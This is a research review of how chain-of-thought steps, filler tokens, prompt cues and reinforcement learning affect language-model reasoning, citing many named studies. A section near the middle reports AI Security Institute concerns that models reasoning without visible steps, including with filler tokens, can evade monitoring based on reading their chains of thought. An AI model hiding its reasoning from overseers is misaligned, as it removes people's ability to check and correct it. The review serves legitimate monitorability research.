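Researchers can test whether a model needs meaningful steps by altering the steps and measuring the effect on its score. They have replaced the steps with rows of dots, put faulty reasoning in the exemplars, and had models write the answer before the steps. The three views lead to different predictions about how these changes affect the score.

If a prompt only has to point the model to an ability it already has, faulty examples should do little harm as long as they still show that the task is to work through a problem. The simplest version of this view also predicts a gain when the steps come after the answer, because the examples still contain the same information about the task.

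On the computation view, steps written after the answer come too late to help. Dots should help if the model only needs more forward passes, since each dot adds one. They should be useless if the model needs to record a result and read it back, as in the problem of the ball under five cups, because they record nothing. Faulty exemplars should do no harm as long as the model's own steps are sound.

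On the imitation view, a model that copies its prompt closely should also copy the faulty reasoning and get the answer wrong. If it only learns from the prompt what kind of text to write, it should produce an ordinary worked solution. Dots shouldn't help in either case, because rows of dots seldom precede answers in training text. Kambhampati and colleagues hold that steps need not mean anything, so they could still expect dots to help a model that had trained with them.

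### Dots, bare equations and late explanations

Wei and colleagues tried three changes to their exemplars. One version gave only an equation before the answer. Another gave a row of dots, one for each character in the equation. A third gave the answer before the usual steps.

The table shows the percentage of questions the largest LaMDA model answered correctly. The word problems in MAWPS are easier than those in GSM8K. In the sports task, the model judges whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible. In the last-letter task, the model joins the final letters of two words, so "Lady Gaga" becomes "ya".

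| Exemplars | GSM8K | MAWPS | Sports | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 | 59.5 | 5.8 |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 85.8 | 77.5 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | – | – |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 61.6 | 7.2 |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1 | 43.6 | 63.0 | 0.0 |

Putting the steps after the answer produced almost none of the gain, and on the last-letter task the score fell to zero. PaLM showed the same pattern on GSM8K. This counts against the simplest version of the location view, because these exemplars contain everything that ordinary ones do. A defender can reply that the prompt locates an ability to work problems out in writing, which a model can use only by writing. That seems reasonable, but the defender must then give up the idea that the steps only display what the model could have done without them.

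Prompting with equations alone didn't help on GSM8K, but it produced about half of the gain from step-by-step prompting on MAWPS and more than half on two other collections of short problems. Wei and colleagues think GSM8K questions are too hard to turn into an equation in one step. In one example, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a table tennis game and 25% more in the second 20 minutes. LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, taking 25% of the minutes instead of the points and also getting the sum wrong. When it wrote sentences first, it worked out that 25% more than 4 is 5 and that 4 + 5 = 9.

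The test with dots was weaker than it looks because the model got far fewer extra passes from the dots than from the sentences about Roger's tennis balls. The equation 5 + 6 = 11 has ten characters even with the spaces, which means at most ten dots, and a single token can hold several dots. Showing that extra passes alone are useless would require rows of dots with as many tokens as the chains they replace.

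### Faulty exemplars

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Boshi Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the exemplars so that the reasoning made no sense but the final answer stayed correct. One problem asks how many chocolates are left if Leah has 32, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. A sound solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The faulty one finds that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

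One study tested text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems. It scrambled the order of the steps in some of the worked examples in the prompt, and in others replaced the steps with ones about different people, objects and numbers.

| Exemplars | Correct (%) | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 15.4 | – |
| Sound steps | 48.5 | 100% |
| Faulty steps | 39.5 | 73% |
| Steps in scrambled order | 23.1 | 23% |
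| Steps about something else | 11.0 | None |

Boshi Wang's group reports that prompts with faulty exemplars reached 80 to 90% of the performance of ordinary step-by-step prompting. That figure is a share of the whole score, including what the model could already do when the exemplars gave only answers. The faulty exemplars kept 73% of the improvement over answer-only exemplars on GSM8K, and 76% on a set of questions that require chaining facts. Sound exemplars were still better overall, but of the 196 GSM8K problems that the model solved with only one of the two prompts, it solved 62 with the faulty exemplars.

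When the exemplars contained faulty reasoning, the model did not copy it. Its steps were nearly always valid when its answer was right, and the researchers could hardly tell them from the steps it wrote after sound exemplars. But when the steps in the exemplars were about something else, 15 of the 20 solutions the researchers read were also off the subject. These often mentioned cats and dogs or bus passengers, and the researchers suspect that such problems are common in the training data.

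Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, made smaller changes and tested them mainly on the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model. The model solved 27.4% of GSM8K problems with correct steps in the exemplars and 10.1% when answering directly. With wrong equations in the exemplars, such as 5 + 3 = 7, it solved 24.4%, which kept 83% of the gain. With Greek letters in place of the numbers, it solved 25.7%. The score fell to 16.6% when the steps were about someone called Teddy and his cookies but the question was about Shawn and his toys. Boshi Wang's group also found that relevance matters much more than correctness.

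The sports task was an exception. A correct exemplar explains that "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible because Murray is a basketball player and being perfect from the line is part of basketball. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh replaced one of the sports with a wrong one, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.0%, slightly worse than guessing. This is probably because the answer depends entirely on whether the two sports match. A wrong sum in an arithmetic exemplar still shows the model that it should add, but an exemplar with two different sports and the answer "yes" teaches the wrong rule, which the model seems to have partly learned.

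These experiments are the best evidence from 2022 for the location view. A model can't learn how to solve word problems from nonsense, so it must already have known how. Boshi Wang's group draws the same conclusion and adds that exemplars mostly show what the output should look like. Their changes had little effect on Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained on worked solutions to both kinds of problem. In early trials with the original GPT-3, ordinary step-by-step exemplars brought little improvement, which suggests that they couldn't supply a skill the model lacked.

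The results are also consistent with the milder imitation view, in which the prompt only shows the model what kind of text to write. They count against close copying, since a model that copied closely would have written nonsense. They barely affect the case for the computation view, because the model's own steps were sound.

*Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reports the same test on newer models. With the same faulty exemplars, ChatGPT solved 79.2% of GSM8K problems and GPT-4 solved 89.5%, almost the same as their scores with sound exemplars. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because these models had probably seen many worked solutions in training and hardly needed exemplars.

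### When the model's own steps change

To find out whether a model relies on its own steps, researchers have to alter those steps directly. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter assistant model from Anthropic on eight multiple-choice tests. They made four changes:

1. They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
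2. They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
3. They had a model reword the chain without changing its meaning.
4. They replaced the whole chain with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest of 100 chains the model had written for that question.

In one problem, the written reasoning clearly determined the model's answer. The problem states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% partway through the written reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

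How much the model depended on its steps varied widely by task. On the AQuA algebra problems, writing the full chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, and accuracy rose from 28% to 43%. On an easy science test, the chain changed fewer than 10% of the answers, and accuracy was 96% with or without it. Greater dependence didn't always bring a larger gain. On a logic test, the model relied on its steps more than it did on any other test except AQuA, but its accuracy rose by only 1 percentage point.

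Rewording the chain made little difference, so the benefit didn't come from a hidden signal in the wording. Rows of dots didn't improve the score at any length, and they slightly lowered it on two tests. These rows were as long as real chains, which fills the gap Wei and colleagues had left. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also reports no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 from other filler text, such as "a b c d e" before a mathematical problem.

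For models up to 2023, the steps had to contain something useful, at least on problems the model couldn't already solve directly. Extra forward passes alone were not enough. This disproves the simple version of the computation view, in which any extra text is enough, and supports the version in which the model stores results in the text.

### How dots became useful

A model might fail to use dots because it can't, or because it never learned to. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers to answer certain artificial problems after a row of dots. On some of these problems, the dots worked as well as written steps.

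Suppose a model has to find out whether any two of 50 numbers add up to 100. None of the 1,225 pairs depends on another, so the network can check different pairs at different dots at the same time and look for a match when it answers. Dots add positions for computation but no layers, because a dot can't carry a result back to the bottom of the network. Pfau and colleagues conclude that dots, unlike written steps, can't take a transformer beyond TC⁰.

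A forum post called *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* takes this as evidence against the idea that language models could carry out long reasoning in secret. That's a fair point about problems with many dependent steps, but a network with dozens of layers can still do quite a few of them in one pass, and dots may help it with the steps that don't depend on each other.

The small transformers were hard to train to use dots, and learned only from examples whose written steps split the problem into independent parts. It was therefore surprising when Ryan Greenblatt found that newer commercial models performed better with meaningless text without any such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites a result in which Gemini 3 Pro had to chain three facts and answer immediately. Its accuracy rose from 18% to 34% when the prompt included a count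 to 300 before the answer.

Repeating the question has a similar effect to adding filler text. On fairly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when it was given either a count to 300 or several copies of the problem. How the prompt explained the numbers made almost no difference, so the gain probably didn't come from the explanation acting as a hint to try harder.

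Brauer and colleagues used two models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, so they could look inside them. One of their questions was "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Mozart died at 35, so the answer is 128. They put dots, counting or the alphabet between the question and the answer.

| Task, for DeepSeek V3 | Without filler (%) | With filler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54 | 72 |
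| Sum of two facts | 21 | 24 |
| Letter in the name of a place or thing | 61 | 70 |
| System of equations | 31 | 61 |

Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally on the first task, but the same numbers or letters scrambled helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because the model had not yet read the question. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, could produce its own filler. When told not to reason in words, it wrote 25 numbers before answering, and its score on the equations rose from 28.7% to 45.8%.

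To see what happened at the dots, Brauer and colleagues converted the network's internal state at each layer into the token it most resembled. When the task was to add two numerical facts, the first number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the total in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers usually appeared but the total did not.

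They then copied the stored internal values at the dots from one question into another that asked for the same addition with a different fact. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and in 13% of cases the model gave it as its answer. The model was therefore using what it had computed at the dots.

However, the dots worked differently from written steps. With dots, the intermediate results for a system of equations formed in the same order of layers as in a direct answer, but across more positions, whereas with written steps each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. The dots seem to help the model do its ordinary one-pass calculation more reliably, which fits the theoretical argument that they add room for calculation but not depth.

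The effect also depends on the model and the task. Brauer and colleagues found only a small gain on one task for a large Qwen model, and none on addition. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that filler helped another Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, with counting variables but not with arithmetic, where it scored close to zero with or without filler. On multiplication, a filler of Fibonacci numbers raised the score by 1.5 points, while names of animals, fruits or colours cut it from about 90% to almost zero, because the model stopped giving short answers and wrote long passages. Some filler changes the kind of text the model writes, as one would expect from the imitation view. Even where filler helped, it helped less than written steps.

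### Harder problems without written steps

The latest models can solve much harder problems than earlier ones without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a problem's difficulty by estimating how long it would take a strong competitor in school mathematics contests. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems at about the 40-minute level without written working. No model AISI had tested earlier got beyond about the 6-minute level.

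AISI cares about this because people supervise AI systems partly by reading their chains of thought. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives the ability to reason without visible steps as one of several reasons for concern. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some of the changes came faster than AISI had expected.

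In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that base models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, are also better at reasoning without written steps. Some changes to the architecture had the same effect. They expect the trend to continue as developers build more intelligent systems.

Whether a problem needs written steps thus depends on the model as well as the problem. In 2022, text-davinci-002 failed most of MultiArith's school problems when it answered directly, while GPT-6 Astra can now answer contest problems directly. This fits the looser version of the computation view, in which steps help when a model has not learned to do the whole task in the passes available. It is also consistent with the theorems, since a problem that takes a student 40 minutes need not require a long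 series of steps that depend on one another. The improvement shows that transformers can do much more without written steps than the low direct scores of 2022 suggested.

The improvement does not support the location view's account of 2022, though. Better training gave newer models abilities that older ones may not have had, so a model's ability to answer directly in 2026 is not evidence that GPT-3 could have done so with the right prompt.

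### Two tokens at the start of an answer

Even if the steps have to contain something useful, the phrase that prompts them may be arbitrary. Sophie Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, using phrases too short to contain an instruction. They worked mainly with Olmo-3-7B, a base model whose training data is public.

They first noticed that half of Olmo's correct answers to MATH-500 problems began with a full stop and two line breaks, compared with 14% of its wrong ones. This could have been a coincidence, so they fixed the opening themselves and let the model continue. They chose it as follows:

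1. They listed the 20 two-token openings that the model was most likely to write on 30 training problems.
2. For each opening, they sampled 16 solutions to each problem.
3. They discarded openings after which the model often failed to give an answer.
4. They kept the opening whose answers agreed most, without checking whether those answers were correct.

They measured agreement by entropy,

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

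where p(a) is the share of the 16 solutions that end in answer a. If all 16 agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, H is 1. The winning opening for Olmo was a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". It scored within 1.1 percentage points of the best of 500 openings they tried.

With that opening, Olmo's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%. A version of Olmo trained further with reinforcement learning scored 75%. The opening "Alright," raised the score of another base model, Qwen3-14B, from 72% to 87%. Sophie Wang's group used the same opening for every problem and every test, so it can't have contained the answers to the 180 additional problems that Olmo solved.

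Olmo also wrote more after the cue, an average of 6,700 tokens instead of 4,800, but more text was not enough to help, which agrees with the early tests of dots. Some other openings led to about twice as much text as the cue and still scored lower than no cue at all. When the researchers cut all the answers off at the same length, the cue scored higher at every limit from 1,000 tokens up.

The kind of text differed, though. After the cue, 97% of Olmo's solutions contained phrases in which it checked its work, such as "Wait, let me double-check", compared with 5% after the opening "To". Accuracy also depended on where the cue appeared. When the researchers inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph, accuracy was about 70%. When they inserted it in any of the next four paragraphs, accuracy fell to between 23% and 30%, below the 38% that the model scored in this test without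 the word. By then, the model had apparently already begun the solution in another style.

### "Chicken" and "duck duck goose"

In the data for Olmo's mid-training, a late stage of a base model's training on selected text, the word "Okay" opens 83% of the worked solutions written by other models. The word itself isn't an instruction to reason, and Sophie Wang's group suspected that this association gave it its effect. To test this, they edited the data and trained the model again from the same starting point, using 10 billion tokens instead of the usual 100 billion.

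In one edit, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the training data. When answers were started with "Chicken", the model trained on the edited data scored 37.2% on MATH-500 and 60.6% on GSM8K, compared with 2.4% and 2.2% for a model trained on the unedited data. The unedited model responded to the word by inventing a problem about chicken nuggets. The edited model solved the given problem, and it still used "chicken" for the bird and the food elsewhere.

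"Okay" still led the model to reason after the edit, with a score of 38.3% on MATH-500, probably because the model had already learned the association in earlier training. But the model almost never chose the word itself any more. After the full stop and line breaks that usually came before "Okay", the word's probability fell from 15% to about 1 in 2 million. A further edit attached "Okay" to short questions and answers, which removed the word's benefit.

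The researchers also replaced "step by step", the phrase from 2022, with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, throughout the mid-training data. They then put one of the two phrases in the prompt and let the model write its own opening.

| Instruction | Unedited data (%) | Edited data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | 12 | 15 |
| "Think duck duck goose" | 6 | 17 |

After the edit, the game's name worked as well as the original phrase. These scores are low, partly because the training runs were short, and the gains are much smaller than those from fixing the opening. "Think step by step" also did slightly better after the researchers removed it from the data, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. The rise from 6% to 17% is harder to dismiss, and the much larger result for "Chicken" supports the same conclusion.

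This is the strongest evidence so far for the mild imitation view. Changing which words came before worked solutions in training changed which words prompted the model to produce them. "Abrakadabra!" did not help text-davinci-002 in 2022, but it might have if enough worked solutions in the training data had started with it.

The experiment does not support the claim that the steps themselves are arbitrary. After the opening "Chicken", the model wrote a normal solution and checked it. The opening "Problem" made Olmo's internal states resemble those it has when reading certain texts about reasoning, but the model scored only 6.3% with it. In one example, it restated the task and listed what to do but never calculated the answer.

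The Olmo result also supports the location view, since two tokens brought out an ability the model already had. Olmo would have started with the cue about 14% of the time on its own. But its training data contained many solutions written by other models, all starting in much the same way, whereas GPT-3 and PaLM learned mostly from text written by people. Sophie Wang's group found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B and acknowledges that the effect may be unusually strong in models like Olmo. "Let's think step by step" may also have worked in 2022 by bringing out an existing ability, but the size of the effect in Olmo is a poor guide to how much ability the earlier models had.

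### A test that could separate the views

Researchers still disagree about where useful steps come from and what they do once the model has written them. The problem of the ball under five cups could help test both questions, because the number of dependent steps is known and chance accuracy is 20%. A researcher could train two copies of an open model such as Olmo, one on the usual data and one on the same data without any worked solutions. Both copies would then track the ball through longer and longer lists of moves, answering either directly, after a string of dots, or after writing the ball's position at each move.

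If dots help only up to a certain number of moves but written positions keep helping beyond that, the model needs the text as memory. Inserting a wrong position halfway through would check this, since a model that relies on the text should end up with the ball under the wrong cup. If the copy trained without worked solutions also benefits from writing positions, the benefit can't come only from imitating such solutions. Prystawski and colleagues found something like this with networks of yes-or-no variables, but they didn't test ordinary language or a large model. Worked solutions would have to be filtered out from the start of training, because "Okay" kept its effect when Sophie Wang's group removed it only from the last stage.

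## Whether the ability was there before training for reasoning

Reasoning models write long chains of thought without being asked, and they score far higher than the base models they were trained from. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to reason, or it may have made them do regularly what the base model could already do occasionally, as the prompt "Let's think step by step" did in 2022. To find out which, researchers search the base model's less likely answers for correct solutions. An ability found this way is latent in the sense that repeated sampling brings it out.

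### Solving a problem at least once

If a model solves a problem with probability p each time it tries, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose the model solves a problem 5% of the time. It fails 64 times in a row with probability 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%, so 64 tries include at least one success about 96% of the time. Under greedy decoding the same model would probably give the same wrong answer every time, so a tester would conclude that it can't solve the problem.

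The score for a whole test is the average over its problems. A model that solves each problem on 5% of its tries has an accuracy of 5%, and so does a model that always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the rest. With 64 tries per problem, the first model scores 96% and the second scores 5%.

Researchers don't know p, so they sample n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones and estimate

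pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. With ten answers, one of them correct, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%.

Lucky guesses can inflate the score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would answer 23% of the problems correctly with 256 tries each, and 64% with 1,024. A language model can do better than random guessing, since it can often rule out most of the numbers. The risk is much smaller in programming, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. To detect lucky guesses in mathematics, someone has to read the chains of thought behind the correct answers.

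### A different first token

A prompt that asks for steps always leaves some doubt about how much the human contributed. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting*, did without one. They gave base models only a question and the letter A, and changed how the software picked the tokens:

1. Take the ten most probable first tokens of the answer.
2. Continue from each of them with greedy decoding.
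3. For each of the ten final answers, measure how far the probability of the chosen token exceeds that of the runner-up, averaged over the tokens of the answer.
4. Return the answer with the largest gap.

In one GSM8K problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of the price. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM 2 immediately answered $60, with a gap of 0.029. When its answer instead began with "We", its tenth choice for the first word, the model calculated a full price of $80 and a saving of $16 on eight glasses. It then gave the correct answer, $64, with a gap of 0.994. Wang and Zhou read the most confident answer to each of 100 GSM8K problems and found a chain of thought in 88% of them.

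| Method, without exemplars | Mistral-7B | PaLM 2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Vote over ten ordinary samples | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Ten first tokens, most confident answer | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 17.5 | 75.1 |

These are percentages of GSM8K problems solved. Ordinary sampling showed little of the ability because the first token nearly always began a direct answer, and a model that has written "5" seldom recovers. Starting from other tokens gave PaLM 2 much of the improvement that a step-by-step prompt gives it, and gave Mistral-7B more than the prompt did. Because the search was small, used the same rule for every question and did not use the correct answers, it is better evidence for the location view than any of the 2022 prompts.

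It worked much less well on artificial problems. On the coin problem, accuracy rose from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 53% to 57% with three and from 48% to 55% with four. Wang and Zhou found that the models could produce correct chains when the solution took one or two steps but began to struggle at three. The models often lost track of the coin partway through. Wang and Zhou concluded that on tasks like these, worked examples do teach the model a procedure, which it mostly copies.

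### Base models with more tries

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. Both got the same prompt, without exemplars. For many of the mathematical models, this prompt included "Please reason step by step", so the comparison shows what training adds to a step-by-step prompt.

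The training method in most of these models, GRPO, has the model write a group of solutions to each problem, for example eight. A program gives each solution a reward r of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the method then weights the solutions by

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes solutions with a positive weight more probable and those with a negative weight less probable. If one solution in eight is right, it gets a weight of about 2.6 and the others get about −0.4 each. If all eight are wrong, they all get a weight of zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

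The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Omni-MATH is a collection of very hard competition problems. The researchers trained the model on some of them and tested it on others.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 try | Omni-MATH, 256 tries | MATH-500, 1 try | MATH-500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
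| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training more than doubled the single-try scores, but with 256 tries the base model did about as well as the trained one, and longer training lowered the trained model's score. On another test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version with 128 tries. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that its trained version solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

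To check whether the base model's correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues took 25 GSM8K problems that it solved on fewer than 5% of its tries and read every chain of thought that ended in a correct answer. For 24 of the problems, at least one chain was sound. The same was true of five of the six clear cases on AIME. They also dropped 12 AIME problems that the base model could occasionally guess without working, and it still caught up with the trained model on the remaining 18.

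They concluded that current reinforcement learning adds no fundamentally new ways of reasoning, and that the base model sets the limit. The results support the narrower claim that most of the improvement on a single try comes from problems the base model could already solve sometimes. The wider claim rests partly on an analysis of only two AIME problems, which measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. The base model's score at 256 tries is a good measure of what it can do within that many tries, but it may be a poor guide to what longer or different training could reach.

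A smaller study has a more striking result but is weaker evidence. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) selected 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered incorrectly under greedy decoding before training and correctly afterward. The base model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each. But it was already right on 23.5% of single tries, and a model with that success rate on every problem would fail 64 times in a row less than once in 20 million cases. Greedy decoding happened to pick a wrong answer on these problems, so the result is almost no evidence about problems that are really hard for the model.

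In a second Qwen model, Du and colleagues found that much of the early gain came from format. The score for correct answers in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share of all answers in that format rose from 9.2% to 53.3%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. They produced about the same effect without training by strengthening the original model's internal signals for things like step breaks and answer markers. Another 2,000 training steps modestly improved the mathematics itself, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

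### Sampling in place of training

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's best solutions more likely, better sampling should do the same job. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this without any training. They aimed to draw each complete solution with a probability proportional to

p(solution)ᵅ,

where p is the probability the base model gives to the whole solution. They set α to 4, which strongly favours solutions the model already considers likely.

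A low temperature does something similar, but one token at a time. Suppose a model starts a solution with A 40% of the time and always finishes it the same way. It starts with B the other 60% of the time and splits evenly between two endings, so each of those solutions has a probability of 30%. The most likely complete solution therefore starts with A. A temperature of ¼ raises the probabilities of the first tokens to the fourth power, so the model chooses A only about 16% of the time. Raising the probabilities of the complete solutions to the fourth power instead gives A about 61%, because this favours openings that lead to one very likely solution over openings that lead to several less likely ones.

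Nobody can list every possible solution to compute these probabilities exactly, so Karan and Du approximated them:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The software picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it.
3. It compares how probable the base model finds the old and new versions, and keeps the new one with a chance that depends on the result.
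4. After ten such attempts, the model goes on to the next block.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on MATH problems | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH-500, the new sampling method achieved 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Lowering the temperature alone produced most of that improvement, which suggests that the base model's ordinary samples set a low baseline. The programming comparison also slightly disadvantages reinforcement learning, because that training used only mathematics. Still, the base model gained 25 points without any new information about mathematics, so it must have had considerable unused ability.

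The method is slow because the model generates almost nine times as many tokens. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a version with similar accuracy that runs 7 to 40 times faster. A 2026 follow-up that shares Karan and Du's main title, *Reasoning with Sampling*, gets better results by restarting from points where the next token is most uncertain.

### What 4% of the tokens can do

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested several of these explanations on the same 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, which are much harder than most of MATH-500. They used a newer base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then changed how the base model generated its answers and measured how much of that gain they could recover.

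Their most successful method ran the base model and the trained model side by side. When the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the software used the trained model's token. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model, which generated about 96% of the text.

| How the answer was generated | Accuracy (%) | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | – |
| Karan and Du's sampling at selected points | 9.8 | None |
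| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.7 | 51% |
| Trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4 | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 100% |

The full version of Karan and Du's sampling did no better on AIME. It left more answers unfinished and more stuck in repetition. On MATH-500 it raised accuracy by only 2.4 points, compared with 13.3 for reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues had started from a lower temperature than ordinary sampling uses, so their baseline already included some of the improvement that Karan and Du reported. But the failure on AIME suggests that favouring a base model's likely solutions helps mainly when those solutions are right, which they often aren't on hard problems.

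Opening with "Alright" also had a smaller effect here than the similar cues that Sophie Wang's group tested on MATH-500. It recovered about a third of the gain, and most of the rest depended on later choices.

A model that was better at the task chose about 250 tokens per answer (4% of an average of 6,217), so the 90.5% does not prove that the base model could nearly do the work by itself. Those 250 choices can carry far more information than an AIME answer, which is only about 10 bits. They also depended on the problem and the text written so far, whereas the phrase "Let's think step by step" was the same for every problem.

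The borrowed tokens also did more than signal caution. Zhang and colleagues examined successful answers to 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts at each. About three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Opening words, pause words such as "Wait" and the prefix "Re" together made up less than 3%. When the researchers made the base model write "Wait" according to a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%. The trained model had apparently learned where a check or a change of direction would help, which is harder to describe as a habit the base model already had but wasn't using.

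With 256 tries per problem, the base model and the trained model scored about the same, at 61.6% and 61.4%, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The combination of the two reached 67.5%. So the trained model's choices were useful in ways that its own score didn't show, although the combination's lead over the base model could be chance. These scores count only final answers, so some of the base model's successes may be lucky guesses. Its answers were also more varied than the trained model's, which gave it more chances to guess right.

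### How training could add an ability

If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, a group of eight attempts has less than a 0.1% chance of including a success, so GRPO would almost never learn from that problem. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work by Foster and colleagues for the more general point that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already gives the desired solutions a reasonable probability.

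That limit can move during training, however. Suppose a problem takes six steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It then solves the problem on 0.07% of its tries, and has only about a 17% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If practice on easier problems makes each step 90% reliable, the model solves the hard problem on 53% of its tries without having learned any new step. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly argues that a task may be within reach of training even if the base model never produces a complete solution, because the model may already be able to do the parts.

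Several experiments support this. Yuan and colleagues, whose work is discussed in *Primitives and Paths*, found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it had only used separately, and that this ability can carry over to new settings. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a small Llama model learned to combine skills through reinforcement learning after being taught the component skills. On unfamiliar combinations, this two-step training worked better than training the model on worked examples of combined tasks. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a number game called Countdown and found that training helped models with unfamiliar problems in ways that pass@k doesn't show.

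Training on the parts helps much less when a task needs one the model has never practised. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained models to organise single numbers into a search structure, then tested them on a similar structure for points in space, which also requires splitting the points along one dimension. The earlier training didn't transfer strongly.

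The most direct challenge to Yue and colleagues comes from longer training on problems that base models do badly on. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues introduced ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL improved results on two-dimensional letter puzzles beyond what the base model could reach. *RL Grokking Recipe* also describes families of artificial problems designed to require strategies the model had not learned. After several stages of reinforcement learning, the model solved one family completely. This is good evidence that training can do more than favour solutions the base model already writes fairly often. Artificial puzzles are a narrow basis for a claim about mathematics in general, but their solutions are unlikely to be in the training data.

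Some other evidence for new abilities comes from tests that allowed too few tries. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that trained models kept a clear lead on scientific questions as the number of tries grew, and takes this as a sign of new reasoning patterns, but the comparison stopped at 16 tries. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model still led by more than 8 points at 64 tries but had lost its lead by 256.

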